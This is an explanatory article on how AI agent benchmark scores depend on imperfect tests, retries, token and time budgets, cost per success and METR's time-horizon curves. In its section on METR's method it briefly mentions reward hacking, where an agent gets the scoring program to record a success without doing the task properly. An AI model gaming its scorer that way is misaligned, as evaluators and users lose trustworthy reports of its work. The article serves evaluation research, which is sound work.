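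In Iyengar's results on HumanEval, the original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A strong model's mistakes are harder to detect, but it makes fewer of them, so its ceiling can still be higher. If the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, the formula would give ceilings of about 97% and 88%. Because the checker's error rate can change with the model, anyone who upgrades the model behind an agent should measure that rate again.

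An accepted wrong answer can also do harm, as when a hidden bug reaches customers. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of up to 8, then looked for the number of tries that gave the highest total. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation cost nothing. Models solve the easy problems in the first few tries, so later tries go to the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

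The formula implies that, for a single task, retrying until an answer is accepted is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than p / ((1 − p)f) times as much harm as a right one does good. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, that threshold is about 2.2. Above it, the user is better off not asking the agent at all.

### How often benchmark tests are wrong

Benchmark tests are prone to the same errors as any other checker, and these errors affect the published scores. The AlphaCode researchers read through solutions that their tests had accepted and found that 62% were wrong. They cut this to 4% by dropping poorly tested problems and generating more tests, which raised the average from 12 to 204 per problem. The solutions came from a million samples per problem, and drawing fewer samples tends to lower the share of false passes.

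Tests for larger software tasks also let errors through. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repairs. They looked for code that the existing tests never ran and had a language model write subtly wrong repairs that still passed, then added tests to catch them. In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

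The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. Some of the rejected patches may be valid. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests demanded details of one particular solution, and the final count still depends on the remaining tests being fair. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems that found 7.8% of passing patches to be wrong. For these agents, which could not retry against the hidden tests, 8% to 20% seems a reasonable range for the share of passing patches that are wrong. That share would probably be larger for an agent that could retry against them.

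Tests can also be too strict. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports that it audited 138 tasks its o3 model did not solve consistently and found tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in 2026 after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, and others passed incomplete work.

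The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by then. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score about 70%. At least ten points of the 80.3% must therefore come from broken tasks, which the model passed because the tests were lax or because it guessed unstated requirements correctly.

Tests that can pass a patch on one run and fail it on another give an advantage to anyone who retries. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems. An agent with 250 attempts has many chances to pass by luck, though removing these problems left their overall results similar.

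The largest errors come from tasks that an agent can pass without doing anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, built an agent that only returns empty responses and tested it on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. It scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. It could pass because some customers ask for something the airline does not allow, and the correct outcome is then an unchanged database. Such an agent would also look perfectly reliable, because it passes the same tasks every time and its pass^k should be 38% for any k.

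Using the same tests to choose and score an attempt hides all these errors. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false passes only because they scored the programs with a second, larger set of tests.

### What a success costs

Failed attempts cost money even when the checker catches them. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that agent scores should always come with their costs, since otherwise researchers can top a leaderboard simply by spending more. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined the two in one number:

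cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p runs on average. An agent that costs $2 per run and succeeds 25% of the time needs four runs on average, so a success costs $8. If the agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite, so Erol and colleagues also compare the agent's cost per success with the cost of hiring a qualified person, and use whichever is cheaper.

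The $8 per success assumes that recognising a success is free. If a person has to spend $30 worth of time reviewing each attempt, every attempt costs $32 and a success costs $128. If a freelancer would do the task for $100, the agent goes from being cheaper than the freelancer to being more expensive, though neither its price nor its success rate has changed.

A cheap automatic check recovers much of the difference, even if it is imperfect. Suppose a test suite accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and a person reviews only what passes. Each success comes with an average of three failures, of which 0.3 pass the tests. The person therefore reviews an average of 1.3 attempts per success, which costs $39. Adding $8 for the runs brings the total to $47.

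Review costs can also reverse a comparison between models. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more issues on SWE-bench Lite than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. They used the benchmark's tests to identify correct patches for free. The last column below adds a hypothetical $5 for each patch a human reviews, assuming the reviewer stops at the first correct one.

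| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Model cost per solved issue | With a $5 review per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $0.12 | at least $64 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $0.54 | $21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $0.64 | $19 |

These models and prices are from 2024, but the same arithmetic applies to any cheap model that needs many tries. The more a review costs compared with a run, the more it is worth spending on a higher success rate per attempt.

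Averages can mislead here, as they do with pass@k. Suppose an agent costs $2 per run, and it succeeds 50% of the time on half of a company's tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. Dividing $2 by the average success rate of 27.5% gives $7.27, which is what the company pays per success if it runs each task once and accepts the failures. If it has to retry until every task succeeds, the easy tasks cost $4 each and the hard ones $40, for an average of $22.

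Elaborate ways of choosing an answer also cost money. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer, on models from 2024 and early 2025. The gains in accuracy rarely justified the extra computation. Newer models did far more to reduce costs, and the cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months.

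### Attempts that nobody can repeat

All these calculations assume that a failed attempt leaves things as they were. This is true in a benchmark, which restores the files or the database before each run. Outside a benchmark, an agent may do something that another run does not undo, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, deleting a file that has no backup or emailing a customer's details to a stranger.

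If each failure does D dollars of damage, a success costs an extra D × (1/p − 1) on average, since there are 1/p − 1 failures for each success. For the $2 agent with a 25% success rate, $500 of damage per failure raises the cost of a success from $8 to $1,508. The owner would not accept some kinds of damage at any price, and in those cases only the chance of succeeding on the first attempt matters.

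Companies can often keep the irreversible step out of the run by having an agent prepare a payment for a person to approve, or work on a copy of the files. Someone then has to review a bad attempt, but the company can try again. When there is no second attempt, a checker placed before the final step can reduce the number of tasks completed. Iyengar found that filtering a coding agent's single attempt through a model judge lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches. That is simply a loss for software patches, but for bank transfers it may be worth rejecting some correct ones to stop some of the wrong ones.

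Attackers often lose almost nothing when an attempt fails and can easily tell when one succeeds, as with guessing passwords. In such cases, pass@k is close to what a determined attacker can achieve. OpenAI has scored some of its cyber tests by pass@12. Pass@k overstates what an attacker can achieve if failed attempts alert a defender who can lock the attacker out.

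## How token and time limits change scores

An agent that has not solved a task can start again from scratch or keep working on the same attempt. AISI calls the first use of inference compute parallel and the second serial. Benchmarks limit serial compute by stopping each run after a set number of tokens, minutes or steps.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how scores change when testers raise these limits far above their usual level. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times, five with oracle feedback and five without. The researchers also reused AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks, bringing the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks.

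The last column below gives the average gain across models from raising the usual published budget to the study's cap. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap per run | Usual budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 |
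| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 10 million | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 100 | 30 million | 0.5 to 16 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 71 | 50 million | not compared | not compared |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | 100 million | not compared | not compared |

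The caps apply to all the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its history at every step, so the total grows much faster than the text it produces. With a history of 50,000 tokens, 200 steps use 10 million tokens.

The harness compacted a history once it passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. To prevent endless repetition, a second language model compared the latest answers and ended the run if three or more in a row meant the same thing.

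With oracle feedback, a run ended at the first fully correct answer. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback was the number of points earned. Without feedback, the model learned after each submission only that its answer had been saved. In both cases, the harness then prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach.

### A curve instead of a single score

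McFadyen and colleagues report each result as a cumulative success curve. Let s_i be the best score that run i ever achieves, which is 1 or 0 on most of the benchmarks, and let κ_i be the number of tokens the run had used when it first achieved that score. For N runs, the curve at t tokens is:

S(t) = (1/N) × (sum of s_i over all runs with κ_i ≤ t)

The curve can rise but never fall, because a later wrong answer does not cancel an earlier right one.

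To test whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log10(2)

The growth rate, g, is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as flat if g is below 1, which means that the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. The test is strict, especially on FrontierMath, which has 12 tasks with five runs each. A single success there in the second half of the token budget adds 1.7 points, enough for the curve to count as still rising.

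On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap, as were all ten models on the narrow cyber tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

### Why the gains differ so much

The usual budgets explain part of the difference. Published tests of software engineering already allow millions of tokens, so there is less left to gain from adding more. Gains on the same benchmarks are larger when measured from a smaller budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

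The 1.3 points for TerminalBench are also measured from a generous baseline. The upper end of its usual range, 7.3 million tokens, corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest for any task. The median task has a limit of 15 minutes, so a published TerminalBench score probably misses more than 1.3 points.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro may be flat because of flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and the models in this study averaged 67% with one long run per task. More tokens cannot help much if most of the unsolved tasks have unfair tests.

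On Humanity's Last Exam, the models mostly used the extra tokens to submit more answers. They had no tools and could write at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, so by 64,000 tokens a model had already submitted several. Published tests of this benchmark normally allow only one. The 11.9-point gain is therefore closer to a pass@k effect than to the benefit of thinking longer about one answer.

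The FrontierMath gain is a better example of serial work helping, since the models could write and run code between answers. But it comes from 12 public problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training. The gain also varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain.

### Resubmitting, with and without feedback

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. The table shows the difference between a model's success rate on its first submission and the share of runs that contained a correct submission by the end.

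| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |

Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. A model told that its answer is wrong keeps trying, whereas one without feedback may stop at that answer. Models achieved 90% of the gain within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

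The gains without feedback overstate what a user would get, because they count any correct submission, even one the model later replaced. When McFadyen and colleagues scored these runs by the first or last submission instead, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The models were prompted to try something different after every submission, which may have encouraged this. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it, so the last submission was as good as the best one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

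A lenient grader would also inflate these gains. GPT-4o-mini graded Humanity's Last Exam, and McFadyen and colleagues checked its grades against those of two stronger models. It had rejected 22 of 184 right answers but accepted only one of 2,186 wrong ones, so grading errors do not explain the gains on this benchmark.

The HealthBench gain is less clear, and part of it is probably noise. On answers where the two stronger models roughly agreed, GPT-4o-mini's score was off by more than 0.2, out of a maximum score of 1, about a third of the time. The errors went equally in both directions, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that they cancel out. That would be true of an average, but these results use the best of several scores, which tends to be one that GPT-4o-mini set too high.

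Without feedback, most runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, before they had used up their token budget. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs used up the budget, but no more than 8% did on any of the other four benchmarks. With this harness, an even higher cap would have made little difference on those four.

### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens for a task can allow one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by cutting their recorded runs short and counting a task as solved if any run found a correct answer within its share of the tokens.

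| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the token budget across several runs helped most where a single answer takes little work. On HealthBench, ten runs scored higher than one once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took 23 million tokens or more, because with a smaller budget each of the ten runs ended before the agent had made enough progress.

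Two features of the comparison favour short runs. Ten runs produce at least ten answers, and the table's figures apply only if someone can recognise a correct one. The single long run also often stopped early under the repetition rule and left much of its budget unused, while ten fresh starts could use more of it. But the short runs were also at a disadvantage, because their agents did not know that their time was short. METR says testers should tell agents their budget in advance, because people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's.

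On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench too. These models can apparently correct mistakes within a run that would have required an older model to start over. A comparison that allows only short runs could therefore understate a new model's improvement over older ones.

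### What newer models do with a large budget

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts, which they measured on the five main benchmarks and the narrow cyber tasks:

- reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs
- efficiency, the number of tokens it writes to solve a task within its reach
- reliability, the share of runs that succeed on such a task

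Reach grew on all six benchmarks. In the fitted model for the narrow cyber tasks, the newest AI system was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a task of average difficulty within reach. The difference was 63 points for FrontierMath but only 3.5 for SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability also improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, rising 22 points on the cyber tasks and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro.

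Efficiency improved less consistently. On the cyber tasks, the newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solved task as the oldest, but token use didn't clearly change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Averages over solved tasks can hide savings, because newer models also solve harder tasks that need more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only the cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest model still used less than half as many tokens as the oldest. Even so, most of the progress they measured came from models solving more tasks and solving them more often.

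AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

Limits do not affect all tasks equally. AISI compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relation was roughly a power law:

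tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 60 times as many tokens if the exponent a is 1, and about 18 times as many if a is 0.7. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise faster than the fitted exponents imply, so they are only a rough guide. The data leave out every task that no agent has solved, and those may need more tokens than the trend suggests.

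A fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first, which can lower a model's measured time horizon. On its narrow cyber tasks, AISI estimated that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

Under the power law, a budget 20 times as large should cover tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so something besides the token limit was also holding these agents back. The limit was still a large part of the problem, and a reader who saw only the 2-hour figure would have badly underestimated the agents.

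### Time and turn limits as hidden budgets

Many benchmarks limit a run's time or number of turns (cycles of the agent's loop) rather than its tokens. To compare these limits, McFadyen and colleagues looked up how many tokens their own runs had used by the time each limit would have stopped them.

Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns, or between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. The highest turn limit is five times the lowest but allows about 34 times as many tokens, probably because the agent rereads a longer history at each turn. Scores from tests that differ only in their turn limit may therefore be much less comparable than they look.

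Under a time limit, scores also depend on factors unrelated to the model's ability. In 15 minutes, a model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 45,000 tokens, and the same model on servers twice as fast can produce 90,000. Time the agent spends waiting for a program to finish also counts toward the limit.

Readers often can't tell what limits applied. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the seven benchmarks, including papers, company reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 93% gave no turn limit. Nearly half did not specify how many answers the model could submit.

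### When a larger budget buys little

An agent that runs out of tokens might have failed even with more. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes and offices from several countries. In the cyber part, led by AISI, testers ran two unnamed models on two sets of hacking challenges, with ten runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

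On Cybench, the harder set, doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly changed one model's success rate, which was only around 10%, even though the model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed runs. It was spending its tokens on approaches that did not work, so reaching the limit often was not strong evidence that the limit was too low. In its failed runs, the other model usually stopped long before the limit. For both models, most of the benefit of extra tokens came before 1 million.

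These results contradict McFadyen and colleagues less than they seem to, because doubling a budget is a small change compared with raising it twentyfold, and weaker models gain less from large budgets. The results also show that the share of runs that hit a limit is a poor measure of how much the limit affects scores, so a tester has to raise the limit and see how scores change.

The exercise also showed that token use depends heavily on the harness, so a budget that is large enough with one set of tools may be too small with another. When the testers removed a tool for running Python code, the agents found workarounds, and success rates fell only slightly. But on the easier set of challenges, one model's token use rose 13-fold and the other's 120-fold.

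The benefit of a larger budget can also depend on the kind of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attacks on Cybench with defensive investigations, in which an agent searches a company's security logs to answer questions about an incident. On the defensive tasks, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question changed its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. On Cybench, letting runs continue past $0.80 raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 18.8 percentage points.

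Kassianik and colleagues explain that spending more money on an attack allows more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start. In an investigation, the extra money often goes to more searches after the agent has already overlooked the crucial evidence.

Their other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-5.5 gained more from spending past $0.80 on defence (6.9 points) than on attack (2.6 points), because it had already solved most of the attack tasks cheaply. Opus 4.8 had little to gain on defence because it already scored 91.3% at $0.80. Some of that score may come from memory, since Opus 4.8 earned half the points when it saw only the questions and not the logs.

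Each run in the test of DeepSeek also had a limit of 250 messages, separate from its spending cap. The limit affected 8 of 93 runs at the lower cap and 14 of 93 at the higher one, so some runs could not make full use of the extra money.

### Reporting results together with their cost

If a score depends on spending, a single number has to leave something out. In July 2026, METR published a list of possible measures, all of them based on two curves: the score an agent reaches for a given amount of spending, and the score a person reaches for the same amount. Spending can mean money, tokens or time, but a comparison with people needs a common unit, usually money. The most important measures are:

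- score at fixed spending: how well the agent does on a given budget
- spending at fixed score: how much it costs the agent to reach a given result
- expenditure horizon: the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed level of spending, which works well if the curve of score against spending flattens early, as on HealthBench. The spending needed to reach a fixed score shows whether an ability is getting cheaper, but it is undefined for an agent that never reaches that score. The expenditure horizon uses the whole curve. It suits tasks where agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, and it stops being useful once agents are ahead at every budget.

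METR (2026) tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of a person's work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record.

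METR then let six models work on the contest for up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 finished with a speedup of about 1.5%. At METR's rate, a person would achieve about 4% for $10,000. The curves for the model and the person cross at $3,300, where both achieve about 1.3%, and that amount is the model's expenditure horizon. GPT-5.5's was $2,300.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best results out of hundreds will keep some that were fast by chance. Not all of the real improvements were useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings.

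The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost. If a 1% speedup costs a person $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120, and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead with $160. If it costs $10,000, the horizons rise to $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. METR's harness was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

METR's measurements may already be out of date. The strongest model in its test was Opus 4.8. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models on a related contest, and Claude Fable 5 got about twice as far as Opus 4.8.

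### Is progress bought with rising spending?

If larger budgets raise scores, some of the apparent progress in AI could come from spending more on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about METR's time horizons, which had been growing exponentially for years, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). METR tries to measure the best a model can do, whatever the cost. Ord compared this to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

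Using data from a METR chart, Ord calculated an hourly cost for each agent by dividing the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour at a 45-minute horizon and $120 per hour at a 2-hour horizon. The chart implies that a human engineer also costs $120 per hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs.

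Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. If so, practical uses of AI would fall further behind the reported time horizons. He also warned that the chart covered few models and that METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI models looked too high.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that total spending can rise either because models use more compute on the same tasks or because they do larger tasks. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but if a person costs $120 an hour, both models cost about 3% of human labour. AI would come closer to being uneconomic only if that percentage rose. Redwood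 Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, but it illustrated the argument with invented data.

In METR's published records of individual runs, the median successful run by recent frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would have cost, on tasks close in length to each model's 50% time horizon. This share did not rise as the horizons grew. Counting only runs that cost less than 1/32 of human labour as successes did not slow the horizon's growth much, and it still doubled about every three months.

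The same records show why Ord's hourly costs came out so high. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on METR's chart it needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and the budget has to be large enough to cover those. Dividing that budget by the horizon therefore overstates the hourly cost of tasks of that length.

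The 3% figure relies on estimated prices and covers only successful runs, which may be mostly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs raises the figure, especially for early reasoning models such as o3, but agents still cost much less than a person.

The figure also excludes the cost of checking the results. An agent that costs 3% as much per run as a person doing the task costs 6% per success at a 50% success rate. If a person needs a tenth of the task's normal time to check each result, the cost per success rises to 26%. That is still cheaper than having a person do the task, but most of the cost is for checking.

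Even very large token budgets can be cheap compared with human work. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for AISI's runs on The Last Ones, which had budgets of up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,400 at $120 an hour. The limit is again about 3% of the human cost, and an expert in network attacks would probably charge more than $120 an hour.

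Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that high costs do not last. It agrees with Ord that models often gain new abilities by producing longer outputs, which makes each use more expensive. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has been falling roughly five- to tenfold per year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

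Ord measures what the best available performance costs when it first appears, while Epoch AI measures what the same performance costs later. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI cautions that the real decline may be slower, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

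## Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% success

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which summarizes an agent's results on many tasks as the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The horizon depends heavily on that rate. An agent with a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success could have a horizon of five hours, or of an hour and a half, at 80%. At 99%, its horizon could be 14 minutes or less than half a minute.

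### How METR measures a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

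*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts per task. In the suite that METR released in January 2026, 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then starts six independent runs of the agent on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards it checks whether the token limit was high enough and looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task properly. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the scores.

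The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task time, because it makes the log odds of success a straight line with slope −β:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

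The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve to each sample.

### What the hours refer to

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, though people often read them as the time an agent can work on its own. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only three or four hours for a 16-hour task. An agent that runs all week on easy jobs does not have a week-long horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

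The person in the comparison is a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire. Someone who already knows the project might do the same work in much less time.

### From 50% to 80% and 99%

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. METR called measurements above that level unreliable on its January suite. The agent's horizon at higher success rates depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

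The simplest shape comes from a model that Toby Ord proposed in 2025, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. An agent fails at a constant rate for each minute of human work in the task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The agent therefore has a half-life, h. It completes half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those of length 2h and an eighth of those of length 3h:

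p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × log2(1/p)

For 80%, log2(1/0.8) is 0.322, and 0.322 × 16 hours is about 5.2 hours. For 99%, log2(1/0.99) is 0.0145, which gives 14 minutes.

Solving the logistic curve for t gives the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/4. If β is 0.6, the factor is (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 95 minutes. With p = 0.99, the bracket is 1/99, the factor is 0.00047, and the 99% horizon is 27 seconds.

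The table adds two other possibilities. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.8. A Weibull curve, p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), extends the half-life model by letting the failure rate change during a task. The failure rate falls over time if κ is below 1, and Zhao cites an analysis that put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

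| Curve with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life (constant failure rate) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 2.8 hours | 3 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 95 minutes | 27 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 30. On a 160-hour task (four working weeks), the half-life model gives a 0.1% success rate, while the logistic curve with β = 0.6 gives 20%. The logistic curve is therefore less favourable for a company that needs dependable work on short tasks, but more favourable for someone who can retry a very long task many times.

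### Why the data cannot settle the 99% horizon

Near the 50% horizon, all these curves are close together. They separate on short tasks, where agents fail so rarely that each failure strongly affects which curve fits. On a 14-minute task, the half-life model predicts 99% success and the logistic curve with β = 0.6 predicts 93%. Over 50 such tasks, the half-life model predicts an average of 0.5 failures and the logistic curve predicts 3.7. If an agent fails three of the 50, the logistic curve fits better, but if those three tasks turn out to have faulty tests, the half-life model does.

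METR gives a similar explanation for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could reach 99% success at any length.

Measuring a 99% time horizon would take many tasks, even if every task were flawless. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so a tester needs about 300 successes in a row at a given length to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%. METR's January suite had 228 tasks across all lengths. Running each task more times would not solve the problem, because an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, and the suite may not include those tasks.

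In practice, a 99% horizon is extrapolated from the middle of the curve, so small changes there change it a lot. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example lengthens the 80% horizon from 95 minutes to about 130, but triples the 99% horizon from 27 seconds to 81. In March 2026, METR discovered that its fitting procedure had contained an unintended penalty term, and corrected its published horizons.

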